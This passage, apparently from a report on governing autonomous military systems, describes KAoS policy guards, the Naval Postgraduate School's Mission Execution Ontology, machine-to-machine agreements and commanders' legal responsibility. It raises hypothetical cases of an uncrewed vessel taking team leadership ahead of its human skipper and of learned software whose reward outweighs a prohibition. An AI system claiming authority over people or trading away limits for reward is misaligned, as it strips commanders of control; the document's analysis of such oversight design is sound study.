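For actions that no policy covers, the administrator sets a default for each domain, meaning a group of actors under common rules. In a "tyrannical" domain nothing is allowed unless a policy permits it, and in a "laissez-faire" domain everything is allowed unless a policy forbids it. (The 2003 version called the permissive setting a democracy.) The default decides cases that OWL's open-world assumption would leave undecided. If the uncrewed vessel belongs to a tyrannical domain, it may not fire without a policy that permits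 it.

### A conflict at the edge of the search area

Nobody has yet decided whether the uncrewed vessel should follow the launch out of the search area when the radio is down. The staff officer might try to write the commander's intent into the rules by adding an obligation for the vessel to follow the launch after sighting it.

The ontology classifies "follow" as a kind of movement, and the new policy does not limit where the vessel may go. The reasoner therefore finds that following the launch could take the vessel out of the search area, which another policy of equal rank forbids. KAoS rejects the obligation and alerts the staff officer to the conflict.

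The staff officer can now rank the prohibition higher, and the vessel will then follow the launch to the boundary and stop. Ranking the obligation higher may not be enough to let the vessel cross, because authorization policies decide whether an action is allowed. The safer method is to add a permission to leave the area while following the launch, and to rank it above the prohibition. This permission could, for example, apply only within two miles of the boundary.

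No program can choose between these for Lind. But the check alerts Lind to the choice before the vessel sails, whereas JC3IEDM or a C2SIM order could carry both instructions without any warning. KAoS makes this check across all the rules in force, whichever mission they came from, while the Mission Execution Ontology attaches its constraints to a single mission plan.

### Enforcement while the system runs

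Full OWL reasoning is slow, so KAoS does most of it when someone adds or changes a policy. It then converts the policies into simple tables and sends them to guards, programs that run alongside each machine or application. Before a machine acts, its software sends the guard a description of the action. The guard checks the tables in order of rank and answers within a few milliseconds.

A guard stores its own copy of the policies. If the radio fails, the uncrewed vessel's guard continues to apply the last rules it received, and a permission with a time limit still expires. But a prohibition that Lind adds after the failure will not reach the vessel.

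Johnson and colleagues demonstrated changing the rules for real robots in work for the Office of Naval Research. One person managed four wheeled robots that were looking for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. After they found it, the operator closed off a staging area for the landing craft, and the returning robots drove around it without changes to their programs. Another policy required the supervisor's approval before the network software could take a robot off its search to restore communications.

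A guard can block a forbidden action, but it cannot make a machine carry out a duty, so KAoS usually monitors the machine and responds if it fails to do so. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a software agent that must report its status to its supervisor every five minutes. If it fails to report, KAoS can look for the fault, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the lapse to a reputation service. Alternatively, a component called an enabler can query the agent and send the report on its behalf.

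An enabler would suit the uncrewed vessel's duty to report contacts. But a report arriving on time would then no longer show that the vessel's own software is working, so the log should record which program sent it.

### Duties that fall on a team

*Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives policies for turning a collective obligation into tasks for individuals. A collective obligation is a duty that a group shares and that its members may be unable to fulfil alone, such as keeping a crew safe. A rule that every sailor must wear a life jacket is instead a separate duty for each sailor, and one sailor's compliance doesn't fulfil another's duty.

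If the team has a leader, the leader must adopt the team's duty as an individual one. Members must notify the leader when something triggers the duty, and the leader may make a plan and ask members to carry out parts of it. If there is no leader, a member that knows it can fulfil the duty must take the lead, and a member that cannot must notify the whole team. A directory accepts only one leader at a time, first come, first served.

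In this scheme, a plan adds a statement to the ontology about what counts as fulfilling the duty. For example, when an astronaut's spacesuit has failed, bringing him to the habitat and nursing him counts as ensuring his safety. Once the team has done both, the reasoner derives that the team has fulfilled its duty. Whoever makes the plan decides what counts as compliance, so van Diggelen and colleagues reserve this power for leaders.

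The policies were tested in a simulated Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers, all of them software agents. In two runs, the astronaut Brenda sees that Benny's spacesuit has failed. In one, Herman is the appointed leader, so Brenda notifies him. He asks a rover to fetch Benny, then Albert to operate, then Anne to nurse, and waits for each to finish before asking the next. In the other, nobody has been appointed leader, and Brenda notifies everyone. Anne takes the lead and asks the whole team to take on the three tasks, and the rover, Albert and Herman each take one.

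In the second run, the rover had to assume the leader role before it could fetch Benny. It used the role only to drive, but the policies allow any leader to make plans and request actions from other members, including people. A military team that allows only people to lead would need an additional policy. Otherwise, if the two craft in the example mission lost contact with Lind, the uncrewed vessel could become leader by registering before the skipper did. The run's log shows four successive leaders but not when any of them stepped down, and an inquiry would need those times.

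The published policies only partly specify who is responsible for a failure. None of them obliges a member to carry out a leader's request. If Albert does not operate, Herman has failed in his duty to ensure Benny's safety, but Albert has broken no policy. The policies resemble the Army's rule that commanders answer for what their subordinates do, but they omit the subordinate's duty to the commander.

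Under centralised coordination, the leader, Herman, would notice that Albert had not reported back. If coordination is decentralised, each member notifies only the next one in line, so a break in the middle of the plan could go undetected. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave failed plans and replanning to later work. They note that having a single leader makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but that the whole team may stop working if that leader is unavailable.

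Other KAoS components handle some failures. Johnson and colleagues describe a demonstration for NASA in which a policy barred a robot from moving, so it could not photograph an astronaut as he had asked. The failure triggered obligations to notify the astronaut and, if he agreed, to find another robot for the task. A second robot took the picture. A later component proposes workarounds, such as using sonar to detect movement when a camera fails.

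### The search on the Navy pier

The largest exercise in this line of work took place on a cluttered outdoor Navy pier, where two people and five robots of different kinds had to find and apprehend an intruder. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes the exercise. The people gave instructions in ordinary language, and the robots could work under direct remote control, search autonomously, or do anything in between. During the exercise, a Commander responsible for the whole team created two subteams, gave each a leader and later changed the arrangement.

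The policies covered four areas:

- the network, where, for example, someone driving a robot remotely could receive smoother video than someone only watching;
- the robots' behaviour, such as areas that they had to avoid and actions for which they had to request permission;
- team roles, with rights and duties that came with being a leader;
- coordination, such as acknowledging requests, notifying teammates and respecting the chain of command.

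Some policies combined these areas. If a robot drove out of radio range, the network software could oblige another robot to move and relay its signal, if the second robot was authorized to act as a relay. All team members normally learned of a problem, but some notices went only to the leader, and KAoS looked up who held that role at the time.

The exercise showed that policies of all these kinds could work together in real time over an ordinary wireless network. How well they worked is unknown, because Johnson and colleagues do not report whether the team caught the intruder, how often a policy blocked a useful action, or how the same team performed without KAoS. They also list no failures, but outdoor trials with five different robots seldom go entirely to plan, so it is hard to tell whether there were none. In 2006 they had said that their next step was to measure the benefits quantitatively.

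### Sharing positions with allies and police

KAoS is used more specifically to decide who may see the positions of friendly forces. Troops need to share these positions to avoid shooting each other, but they also need to protect the information. Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Regulating the Exchange of Tactical Military Information*, explain that the Department of Defense separates the networks of different organisations and connects them through a few checkpoints. Two soldiers standing side by side who are allowed to exchange data may therefore still have to send it through a distant checkpoint, which may be out of reach.

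In KAoS, each radio or computer in the network has its own guard. One sample policy permits U.S. forces to send tracking data to British forces less than five kilometres away. Another requires an intelligence officer to approve most such data before it can go to local police. When that policy applies, the software finds a person in the required role and prompts them to allow or refuse the transfer.

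Obligations here fall on the software that delivers the messages. It may have to remove details, delay a message until an operation is over, log the exchange or notify someone. It can also replace a unit's identity and position with a no-fire zone, so that the recipient learns where not to shoot without learning who is there. The programs that send and receive the messages need not cooperate with KAoS or contain any code for it.

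Bunch and colleagues present this as a demonstration and report no field trial with troops. Army researchers adopted the policy language for work on unattended sensors and for helping intelligence analysts comply with sharing rules. KAoS is probably easier to apply to messages than to weapons, because all message data pass through software that can inspect them, and the content already has standard labels.

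### Authority by agreement

KAoS policies are imposed on agents from above. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast them with norms, which agents adopt for themselves, and want policies to bind even agents that have not consented to them or are unaware of them. This protects against faulty and malicious machines, which would not keep an agreement.

In *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005), the Australian defence scientists Lambert and Scholz proposed nearly the opposite, Ubiquitous Command and Control, in which every platform has some ability to command and control, and people and machines form command relationships by agreement. If an enemy destroys the commanding ship, the remaining platforms reorganise. Scholz and Lambert's *Ubiquitous command and control* (2007) presents it as a conceptual framework.

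Lambert and Scholz extend mission command, which grew out of German *Auftragstaktik*, to "mission agreement", in which intent can start anywhere in the network and spread if it gains support. A machine's authority depends on the role it takes on in an agreement rather than on a preassigned rank, and that role should reflect its competence. They accept that "competitive advantage can override military rank". They would also let a weapon decline a target when it detects a breach of the rules of engagement, and would record any decision to override the refusal.

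Their Legal Agreement Protocol works like a contract. Lind might request a search of the western half, and the uncrewed vessel might propose to complete it by nightfall. If Lind then invites a formal offer and accepts it, both are bound. Either side may withdraw without penalty before acceptance, but a party that breaks the agreement afterwards is liable for damages.

An agreement of this kind records who owes what to whom, and a statement of accountability needs all three parts. A KAoS policy names the actor and the action but has no standard place to name the person the actor must answer to. However, the uncrewed vessel cannot pay damages, so somebody would have to decide which person or organisation is liable if it breaks the agreement.

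The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether designers can foresee what the machines will face. Imposed rules work on very simple machines but can fail in situations nobody considered. Agreements can adapt, but only among machines that can judge an offer and reliably keep their agreements. The proposals also overlap. Johnson and colleagues allow actors to bind themselves to a set of policies by agreement, and Lambert and Scholz say their scheme will need extra rules, which might include giving priority to the intent of higher ranks.

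Australian doctrine has since moved partly toward Lambert's view that machines could perform command and control functions. Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber C2*, believe this view was contentious when he argued for it. They describe the current Australian concept as "hierarchical command, agile control". Command still passes from superior to subordinate, but control can run sideways between units, and a machine may exercise control.

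### Where a policy stops

A guard checks an action as the machine's software describes it. Suppose Lind permits the uncrewed vessel to fire on the launch, and the vessel's image recognition labels a fishing boat as the launch. The description names the permitted target, so the guard allows the shot. A policy can reduce this risk by requiring a person to confirm the identification. In the landing demonstration, a robot had to get help when it could not classify an object, but such a rule would not be triggered if the robot misclassified an object with high confidence.

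KAoS can likewise govern only the actions that its ontology includes, so the developers have to anticipate which ones will need rules. If the ontology treats firing the gun as the only use of force, then ramming the launch counts as movement within the search area, which the policies permit. Johnson and colleagues also exclude control that must respond in real time, such as keeping a robot balanced.

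KAoS must also recognise the actor, so each robot needs a software layer that translates its native commands into the ontology's terms. KAoS cannot apply its policies to a contractor's vessel without that layer. Other participants can refuse the vessel's messages, but they cannot stop it from moving or firing.

Even a policy that works as intended does not settle who must answer for the result. If the vessel fires on the fishing boat with a valid permission, the records can show which policy allowed the shot, when someone last changed that policy, and that the vessel broke no rule. They do not establish whether the staff officer who wrote the policy, the developer of the image recognition, or Lind must explain the shot, or to whom. Legal liability is a further question, which a commander's advance control directives raise more directly.

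Responsibility is harder to assign when software changes the permissions. In a demonstration with security robots, a component called Kaa monitored an area that the operator had closed to them. When it detected a fire there, it lifted the ban for robots that could help. If one of those robots had injured someone, the operator could fairly say that they had closed the area. An investigator would then need to know who had authorised Kaa to open it and on what conditions, neither of which is in the operator's policy.

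## The Mission Execution Ontology: checking a robot's orders before it sails

KAoS checks each action just before a machine performs it, whereas researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, check a machine's whole plan before it sets out. They have worked since the 1990s with underwater vehicles, which are out of contact for much of a mission, so a commander may be unable to correct an order after launch. The aim, according to the school's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems and Robots*, is to give commanders confidence that distant vehicles will follow their orders and do nothing they have been told not to do.

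The group's main tool is the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO), an OWL model of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. A planner describes a mission in these terms, and a reasoner checks the description for gaps and contradictions.

### A ship's crew in software

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) builds on a control system called the Rational Behavior Model, whose three levels copy the division of work on a naval vessel.

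| Level | Who does this on a crewed ship | Example for an uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Search the western half, then return |
| Tactical | Watch officers | Steer a search pattern and watch for contacts |
| Execution | Junior crew | Turn the rudder 30 degrees to the left |

The strategic level starts one task at a time and waits for the tactical level to reply. The tactical level can reply only that the task succeeded, that it failed, or that continuing would break a constraint. Other details, such as the pattern the vessel steered, stay at the lower levels.

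This division keeps the part that people must approve short enough to check completely. Nobody can test a search routine against every possible seabed, but if the routine breaks down, the strategic level handles this like any other failed task, and the plan already specifies what the vessel does next. A time limit handles routines that never finish. Under these conditions, the School's researchers would accept experimental AI software at the tactical level, but not at the strategic level.

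Brutzman and colleagues start from the way armed forces already control people who may use force, through training and rules of engagement. They derive four requirements for robots:

- Predictability: the methods of control are reliable enough for people to predict what the robot will do in any situation.
- Authority: qualified, well-informed people have ultimate control over the outcome, even if only indirectly.
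- Responsibility: people can trace any failure to a specific human party, such as a programmer, manufacturer, operator or leader.
- Liability: the parties who develop and use the robot can reasonably foresee the outcomes for which they are liable.

"Responsibility" in this list is mainly about tracing causes, and the list doesn't specify who must explain a failure to whom. Liability depends on predictability, because an operator cannot foresee what an unpredictable machine will do. If a robot surprises everyone, the list could therefore leave nobody liable. The Army's rule that commanders answer for whatever happens in their command is broader, but the two can coexist, since a commander may have to explain an accident for which no court would punish them.

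### Three exits from every goal

At the strategic level, a mission is a flow graph called a Mission Execution Automaton. Each node is a goal, meaning a task that takes time, such as searching an area. Each goal has three exits, called succeed, fail and constraint. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) presents this three-way logic.

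In mathematical terms, the graph has a finite set of states Q (the goals and the end points), a starting state q₀, a set of final states F, and a set of replies Γ = {succeed, fail, constraint}. The transition function

δ: (Q \ F) × Γ → Q

takes the current goal and the reply and gives the next state. Another function specifies which tactical behaviour the vehicle starts for each goal. Because δ depends only on the current goal and the reply, and not on how the vehicle got there, a planner can check every decision in a mission of n goals by checking 3n exits.

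In this scheme, a vehicle takes the fail exit only after an irrecoverable failure, such as the loss of its engine. If the engine does not start at the first attempt, the vehicle is still pursuing its goal and takes no exit.

The constraint exit is for a task the vehicle could continue but should not. Suppose a drone is carrying blood to a field hospital. If its battery is failing, it should land as soon as it can. If a rescue helicopter enters its air corridor, it should wait nearby, because it may still be able to deliver the blood. With only two exits, the drone would treat the helicopter as a failure and land. This would avoid a collision but give up a delivery it could have made a few minutes later.

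The third exit, a "constraint" reply, also makes the planner decide in advance what the vehicle should do when a rule blocks its task. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), however, this reply can mean that finishing the task would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded. An investigator who finds the reply in a log needs another entry to know whether the vehicle met an ethical limit or ran out of time.

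### From a command language to OWL

Planners write missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), an XML format with a fixed vocabulary of goals. An AVCL search goal for one of the School's underwater vehicles specifies a rectangle 500 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, a range of depths, and a required detection probability of 0.8. The goal defines a successful search, and the vehicle's tactical software chooses the route.

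Conversion programs translate the same AVCL file into several other languages. A person can step through the Lisp and Prolog versions at a keyboard, and a reasoner can check the OWL version against the ontology. The single source file matters because the vehicle should run the plan the commander approved. The conversion programs also need testing, because an error in one could make the reasoner check a different mission from the one the vehicle carries out.

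The group first used Prolog for validation but gave it up because Prolog is potentially undecidable, meaning that a check might never finish. The standard logical form of OWL is less expressive, but a reasoner for it always finishes in principle.

In the ontology, a mission includes goals, starts with exactly one of them, and may have constraints. A constraint on the whole mission applies to all its goals. The relation canExecute links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and canIdentify links it to a constraint whose imminent violation it can recognise. A mission suits a vehicle only if canExecute links the vehicle to every goal and canIdentify links it to every constraint. For example, a planner could give a vessel without sonar a surface mission, but not one with a constraint to avoid submerged wrecks.

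### The search at sea as a graph

In the example mission, the uncrewed vessel's part could consist of three goals.

| Goal | Succeed | Fail | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the western half | Vessel sights the launch: go to 2 | Half covered without a sighting, or search equipment lost: go to 3 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Shadow the launch and report | Crewed boat takes over: go to 3 | Vessel loses the launch: go to 3 | Go to 3 |
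| 3. Return to harbour | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The vessel's existing rules become three constraints: it must stay inside the search area during goals 1 and 2, report contacts within five minutes, and not fire at any point in the mission without Lind's permission.

The vessel can reach goal 3 in five ways: directly from goal 1 after a failure or a constraint, or through goal 2 by any of its three exits. Goal 3 then ends in one of three ways, so the mission has 5 × 3 = 15 possible paths. Five end with the mission complete and ten with an abort. A planner can read all of them in a few minutes, but the number grows quickly as goals are added. A mission with eight goals can have up to 3⁸ = 6,561 paths, but only 24 exits to check.

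The exit labels do not measure whether the mission was useful. If the vessel searches its half and finds nothing, it leaves goal 1 by the fail exit, yet Lind has learned what the search was meant to find out.

The staff officer might want the vessel to go back to searching if it loses the launch. An arrow from goal 2 to goal 1 would create a loop and allow an unlimited number of paths. The group at first restricted loops because they made proofs difficult. By 2022 the group allowed them if the planner adds a time limit, which in this mission could be nightfall.

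Brutzman and colleagues say that the MEO supports proofs of three things about a mission: that the vehicle can complete the goals, that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one run might achieve the goals. For the example, the last is the path on which every goal succeeds. The claim about constraints is the most important one, and it rests on several premises:

- the vessel can identify every constraint that applies to its current goal;
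- it recognises a looming violation every time, and early enough to avoid it;
- it then leaves the goal at once by the constraint exit;
- whatever it does next, including an abort, is itself permissible.

The reasoner can check only that the plan contains the right statements, such as "the vessel can identify a missing permission" and "the constraint exit of goal 2 leads to goal 3". The other premises are assumptions about the vessel and the sea. Even an abort can cause harm if the vessel stops its engine and drifts into a shipping lane.

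The reasoner also has no information about what a goal or constraint means. If the staff officer mistakenly applied the boundary rule to the whole mission and the harbour lay outside the search area, the vessel would abort whenever it tried to go home. The plan would still pass, because the ontology records neither the position of the harbour nor the shape of the area. KAoS detected a similar conflict between following the launch and staying inside the area, since its ontology classifies following as a movement. The School's method relies on simulation and people reading the plan to find such mistakes.

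The plan does specify that the vessel gives up the chase and goes home if the launch leaves the area while the radio is down. If Lind would rather have the vessel wait at the boundary and try to make contact, the staff officer can add a goal for this and connect it to the constraint exit of goal 2, which brings the number of paths to 21. Both plans pass the check, so Lind decides which to use.

### Why OWL accepts an incomplete plan

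OWL's open-world assumption causes particular trouble when the purpose is to find what is missing. The relation between a vehicle and its constraints is a good example. OWL can easily express the following rule:

canPerform(v, m) ∧ hasConstraint(m, c) → canIdentify(v, c)

In words, if vehicle v can perform mission m, and m has constraint c, then v can identify c. A person reads this as a test that the vehicle must pass. Suppose the staff officer records that the uncrewed vessel can perform the search, but nobody has recorded whether it can recognise a missing permission to fire. The reasoner infers from the rule that the vessel can recognise a missing permission, and reports no error.

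Brutzman and colleagues report that restrictions they wrote to limit the model sometimes add to it, because the reasoner infers things nobody had mentioned. For example, it infers an unnamed goal for a mission with no stated goal.

Names also caused trouble, because OWL can treat two names as referring to the same thing. Each exit may lead to only one next goal, so if a planner accidentally connects the fail exit of a search to both "return to harbour" and "return to the flagship", the reasoner can infer that these are the same goal. To prevent this, planners have to remember to declare in every mission that the goals are different.

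In 2022 the group was exploring a remedy, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which is used to check data. Its rules, called shapes, specify which statements a record must contain, and a program reports every record that lacks one. A shape could require each mission to have exactly one starting goal, and the check would then fail if a mission had none or two. Queries can also find gaps by listing every constraint that has no matching canIdentify statement in the file.

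Both methods solve the problem of missing statements. Neither shows that the statements in the file are true.

### Four missions in the 2020 study

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty. Raytheon, the weapons maker where Wu worked, funded the study.

| Mission | Task of the uncrewed system | What makes it harder | Qualification level |
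|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find and track the sailor until rescue | Little, since the ship is close by | Basic |
| Lifeboat | Find and follow a drifting lifeboat and relay messages | Distance and broken communications | Intermediate |
| Pirate boats | Overtake pirates who threaten a merchant ship, warn them, and attack if authorised | Lethal force and long duration | Advanced |
| Hospital ship decoy | Protect a naval force against a deceptive enemy | Signals that make a hospital ship look like a warship | Operational standard |

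The qualification levels follow the way navies qualify sailors. A vehicle would have to show that it can handle one level of difficulty before commanders gave it missions at that level.

Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School divide the sailor-overboard mission into launch, rendezvous, tracking the sailor until they are safe, and return. Because the ship is close, a person can take direct control of the vehicle, or order it to stand off if it gets in the rescuers' way. Nobody can do this in the lifeboat mission if communications fail, so the orders have to specify default behaviour in advance.

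In the pirate mission, the human commander must confirm the identification of the boats and authorise lethal force. The study also considers whether a vehicle running out of ammunition should fight on or stay in reserve. Answering this with the MEO means choosing a branch for it before the mission starts, as with the launch leaving the search area.

The hospital ship mission compares two plans. In the first, the vehicle detects a warship's radar or radio signals and attacks immediately, which results in a war crime. In the second, the vehicle first checks whether the contact is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and a person must confirm the result and authorise force. The vehicle does not attack, but reports the threat and looks for the real enemy. The comparison illustrates the danger of responding by reflex, but it is not an experiment, because the researchers designed both plans and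 included hardly any identification step in the faulty one.

Brutzman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that commanders can keep control of uncrewed systems over long distances and times if they give well-defined orders and protect those orders in transmission. They also concluded that any system capable of lethal force needs human supervision. The evidence for these conclusions comes mostly from design work and simulation. The researchers claim simulated evidence that their missions are correct, but they list demonstrating the full method on all of the missions, followed by field experiments, as future work.

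The School has tested parts of its approach at sea. Phoenix, an underwater vehicle about six feet long, ran missions in the mid-1990s with a strategic level written in Prolog, which derived the vehicle's actions from rules and facts. The program worked well, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove such a program correct. Phoenix's larger successor, Aries, used a finite graph instead, which let them check that every possible outcome led where they intended. Neither vehicle's mission software included ethical constraints, so the sea trials support the three control levels, the command language and the use of finite graphs, but not the constraint exit.

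Simulations have tested the constraint exit. By 2020 the group could run an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission in which the program announces each goal and a person types in whether it succeeded, failed or violated a constraint. It makes no difference for checking the graph whether the reply comes from a person or a vehicle. But because the person identifies the violation, the test cannot show whether a vehicle would have noticed it.

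### Whether the vehicle sees the violation coming

Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their work assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to breach a constraint. The proof that no run breaks a constraint depends on this assumption, which holds much better for some constraints in the example mission than for others.

To stay inside the search area, the vessel must know its position and turn before it reaches the boundary. At 20 knots it covers about 100 metres in ten seconds, so if its software checks the position every ten seconds, it has to turn at least that far from the boundary. Jamming of satellite navigation would make it much harder for the vessel to stay inside the area. A planner can reduce this risk by adding a constraint that the vessel may continue only while its navigation is accurate, but the vessel must then recognise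 when it is not.

Permission to fire is easier to check, because the software only has to verify a message's sender, target and age. Lind's wish to avoid harming other traffic is the hardest to turn into a constraint, since the vessel has to distinguish a fishing boat from a minelaying launch, perhaps at dusk and in rain.

The ontology has one relation, canIdentify, for all three. The relation is either present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish a vessel that always reads a clock correctly from one that usually recognises fishing boats. Suppose a vessel's software recognises 99 out of 100 looming violations, and the vessel encounters one on each of 50 missions. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The reasoner would report for each mission that no violation is possible.

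The group's best answer is to replace constraints that are hard to check with easier ones. In the hospital ship mission, the vehicle doesn't need to be certain that it has identified the ship correctly. It only has to detect that no person has confirmed the identification, which makes the guarantee against unauthorised fire much more credible. This moves the difficulty to Lind, who may see only the data that the vehicle sends, so an enemy who fools the vehicle's sensors may fool Lind too unless Lind has another source. The method also works only for deliberate acts that can wait, such as firing a gun, and not for avoiding collisions, because a vessel cannot request permission every time it might hit something.

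The qualification levels proposed in 2020 offer another remedy, because tests could decide whether a vehicle should get a canIdentify statement for a particular constraint. The tests would measure error rates in particular conditions, so the statement would need to include both the error rate and the conditions. A vessel might qualify to identify small boats in daylight but not at night, and the planner could then add nightfall as a constraint.

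### Against deontic logic and learned policies

Brutzman and colleagues reject logics of action and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, on the grounds that these approaches often run into philosophical problems and are neither scalable nor easy to deploy. They do not name the problems, but a well-known one is Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, if a vessel ought to report a contact, it follows that the vessel ought to report the contact or sink it. A designer would not want a robot to treat that conclusion as an instruction.

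Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, whose work Brutzman and colleagues cite, want a robot to act only when it can prove in deontic logic that the action is permissible, and to be able to explain the proof in ordinary English. This also serves the School's aim of orders that people can understand. Defenders of deontic logic can also point out that much work in the field concerns what someone ought to do after breaking a rule. The MEO offers little help with this, because its plans assume that the vehicle leaves each goal before it breaks a constraint. If a current carries the uncrewed vessel across the boundary, none of the three exits means that a violation has already happened.

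KAoS is evidence for both sides. Its rules about what is permitted and what is required were fast enough for real robots, but only because it used precomputed tables instead of a full deontic logic.

Brutzman and colleagues consider answer set programming a more promising alternative. It is a form of logic programming that finds all solutions consistent with a set of rules. They cite work by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that represents the conflicting actions of several agents and weighs competing ethical priorities. In the MEO, the person who writes the plan must settle such conflicts in advance. Brutzman and colleagues accept this limit because commanders may find the more detailed representation hard to read.

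They object to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards, because it is hard to guarantee how the software will behave. If finding the launch earns a reward and entering a forbidden area brings a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The danger is greater when the software also learns the rewards, and proving that it behaves correctly is even harder.

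This objection is strong against systems that put everything into one reward, but some designs don't. A constrained method sets a separate limit that holds however large the reward, and developers can also place a checker between the learned software and the machine to block forbidden actions, much as a KAoS guard does. Brutzman and colleagues cite Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, who constrained Markov decision processes (models that choose actions under uncertainty) to follow ethical precepts such as the Golden Rule. Such models also represent the chance that an action goes wrong. A planner could use one to tell Lind that a route carries a two per cent risk of leaving the area, a probability that canIdentify cannot express.

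The School's method lets a commander read the entire strategic plan and see which branch follows each reply. The goals must be listed in advance, so the method does not extend to software that sets its own subtasks as it runs. The guarantee is also not absolute, because in practice learned software may identify the contacts. The 2020 study accepts machine learning for classifying contacts from noisy sensor data, but rules it out for following rules of engagement. If a learned classifier decides whether a boat is neutral, its mistakes can make the vehicle break the rule.

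Brutzman and colleagues judge their approach comparable or superior to the others in expressiveness, and better suited to military practice. They base this on each method's features and do not test several methods on the same mission. A useful test would run each method on the hospital ship scenario with imperfect sensors and count wrongful attacks and missed threats.

### The person who approves the plan

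The 2017 paper argues that readable orders make it possible to hold one person legally and morally responsible for defining the mission correctly. In the example, that person would be Lind. This responsibility covers the plan but not the vehicle, so if the manufacturer had wrongly claimed that the vessel could identify fishing boats, an inquiry would also have to look at the manufacturer.

The ontology is little help with such an inquiry. The 2020 study's diagram connects missions, goals, intended outcomes, constraints, end conditions, vehicles and their features. It includes no commander and no relation for approving a mission or making a canIdentify statement. The study proposes recording the approval outside the ontology. The commander would sign the orders digitally, and ships and other units would keep a shared ledger of all messages sent and received. If an enemy captured a vessel and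 used it to attack a neutral ship, the ledger could show that no commander had ordered the attack. A signature would also let the uncrewed vessel verify that a permission came from Lind, a check that C2SIM leaves to each developer.

The project's public record since 2022 shows more change in scope than in evidence. Its website is now titled *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* instead of referring to unmanned systems, but its aim is still to produce orders that people and robots can both understand. The Naval Postgraduate School's undated project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describes the ontology's concepts as demonstrated in tests and simulation, with field experiments still to come. Other researchers, including Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, have worked on shared vocabularies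 for robot ethics.

The Naval Postgraduate School has also experimented with adding legal accountability to the ontology. One file, numbered 3.1-DADM, contained classes for keeping that accountability continuous through the phases of an operation and when command and control passes from one party to another, as it would if the skipper took over the uncrewed vessel from Lind during the search. But the classes were only headings with short comments, and a later edit deleted them from that file.

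## Advance control directives and the commander's legal responsibility

A commander's signature on a plan shows who approved a mission, but not whether that person is legally liable or deserves blame for what an autonomous system then does. Criminal law can hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but lawyers disagree about whether this doctrine can cover machines. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deserve blame for a machine's choices. The proposed advance control directive, which came out of these disputes, would have the commander decide in writing, before launch, what the system may do while nobody can supervise it.

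### Liability for a subordinate's crimes

Command responsibility is the doctrine under which a superior can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. Its modern form comes mainly from the judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. (The United States has not joined that court, though an American military commission applied an early and much harsher version to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945.) A prosecutor has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, and then three things about the superior:

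- Effective control: the superior was actually able to prevent or punish the crime. Rank does not decide this, since a colonel may have lost all influence over a mutinous unit.
- Knowledge: the superior knew about the crime or should have known. The Yugoslav tribunal looked for information that ought to have prompted the superior to ask questions. The wording of the Rome Statute can also reach a commander who neglected to stay informed.
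- Failure to act: the superior did not take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

Suppose the search at sea takes place during an armed conflict, and the skipper deliberately steers the uncrewed vessel into a fishing boat to kill the civilians aboard. Lind, the commander, has effective control over the skipper and can relieve the skipper or refer the case for prosecution. If the skipper announces the plan over the radio and Lind does nothing, Lind is liable for failing to prevent the crime. If Lind finds out the next day and hides the report, Lind is liable for failing to punish it. If the radio was down, nothing had suggested such a plan, and Lind refers the case as soon as the crime comes to light, Lind is not liable, though the Army would still hold Lind accountable.

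Distance can also help a defendant. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to take measures from another country. A commander whose vessel is out of radio contact could make a similar argument.

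### A machine in the subordinate's place

The doctrine is harder to apply if the vessel's own software steers it into the fishing boat. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that command responsibility does not fit such a case. Most war crimes require a state of mind, such as intent to kill civilians. A machine has none, so it commits no crime that the commander could be held responsible for or have a duty to punish.

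Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed in 2017 to adapt the doctrine instead, under a standard he calls dynamic diligence. Commanders would have to keep reviewing how a machine performs and adjusting how people work with it. Most of the doctrine's elements have a reasonable counterpart for a machine. Lind can recall the vessel or restrict what it does, and test reports and logs can give Lind reason to know that something is wrong. In place of punishment, Lind could withdraw the vessel from service and have the staff find the fault. But there is still no underlying crime, and criminal courts are wary of extending liability by analogy, so an adapted doctrine would probably need new law.

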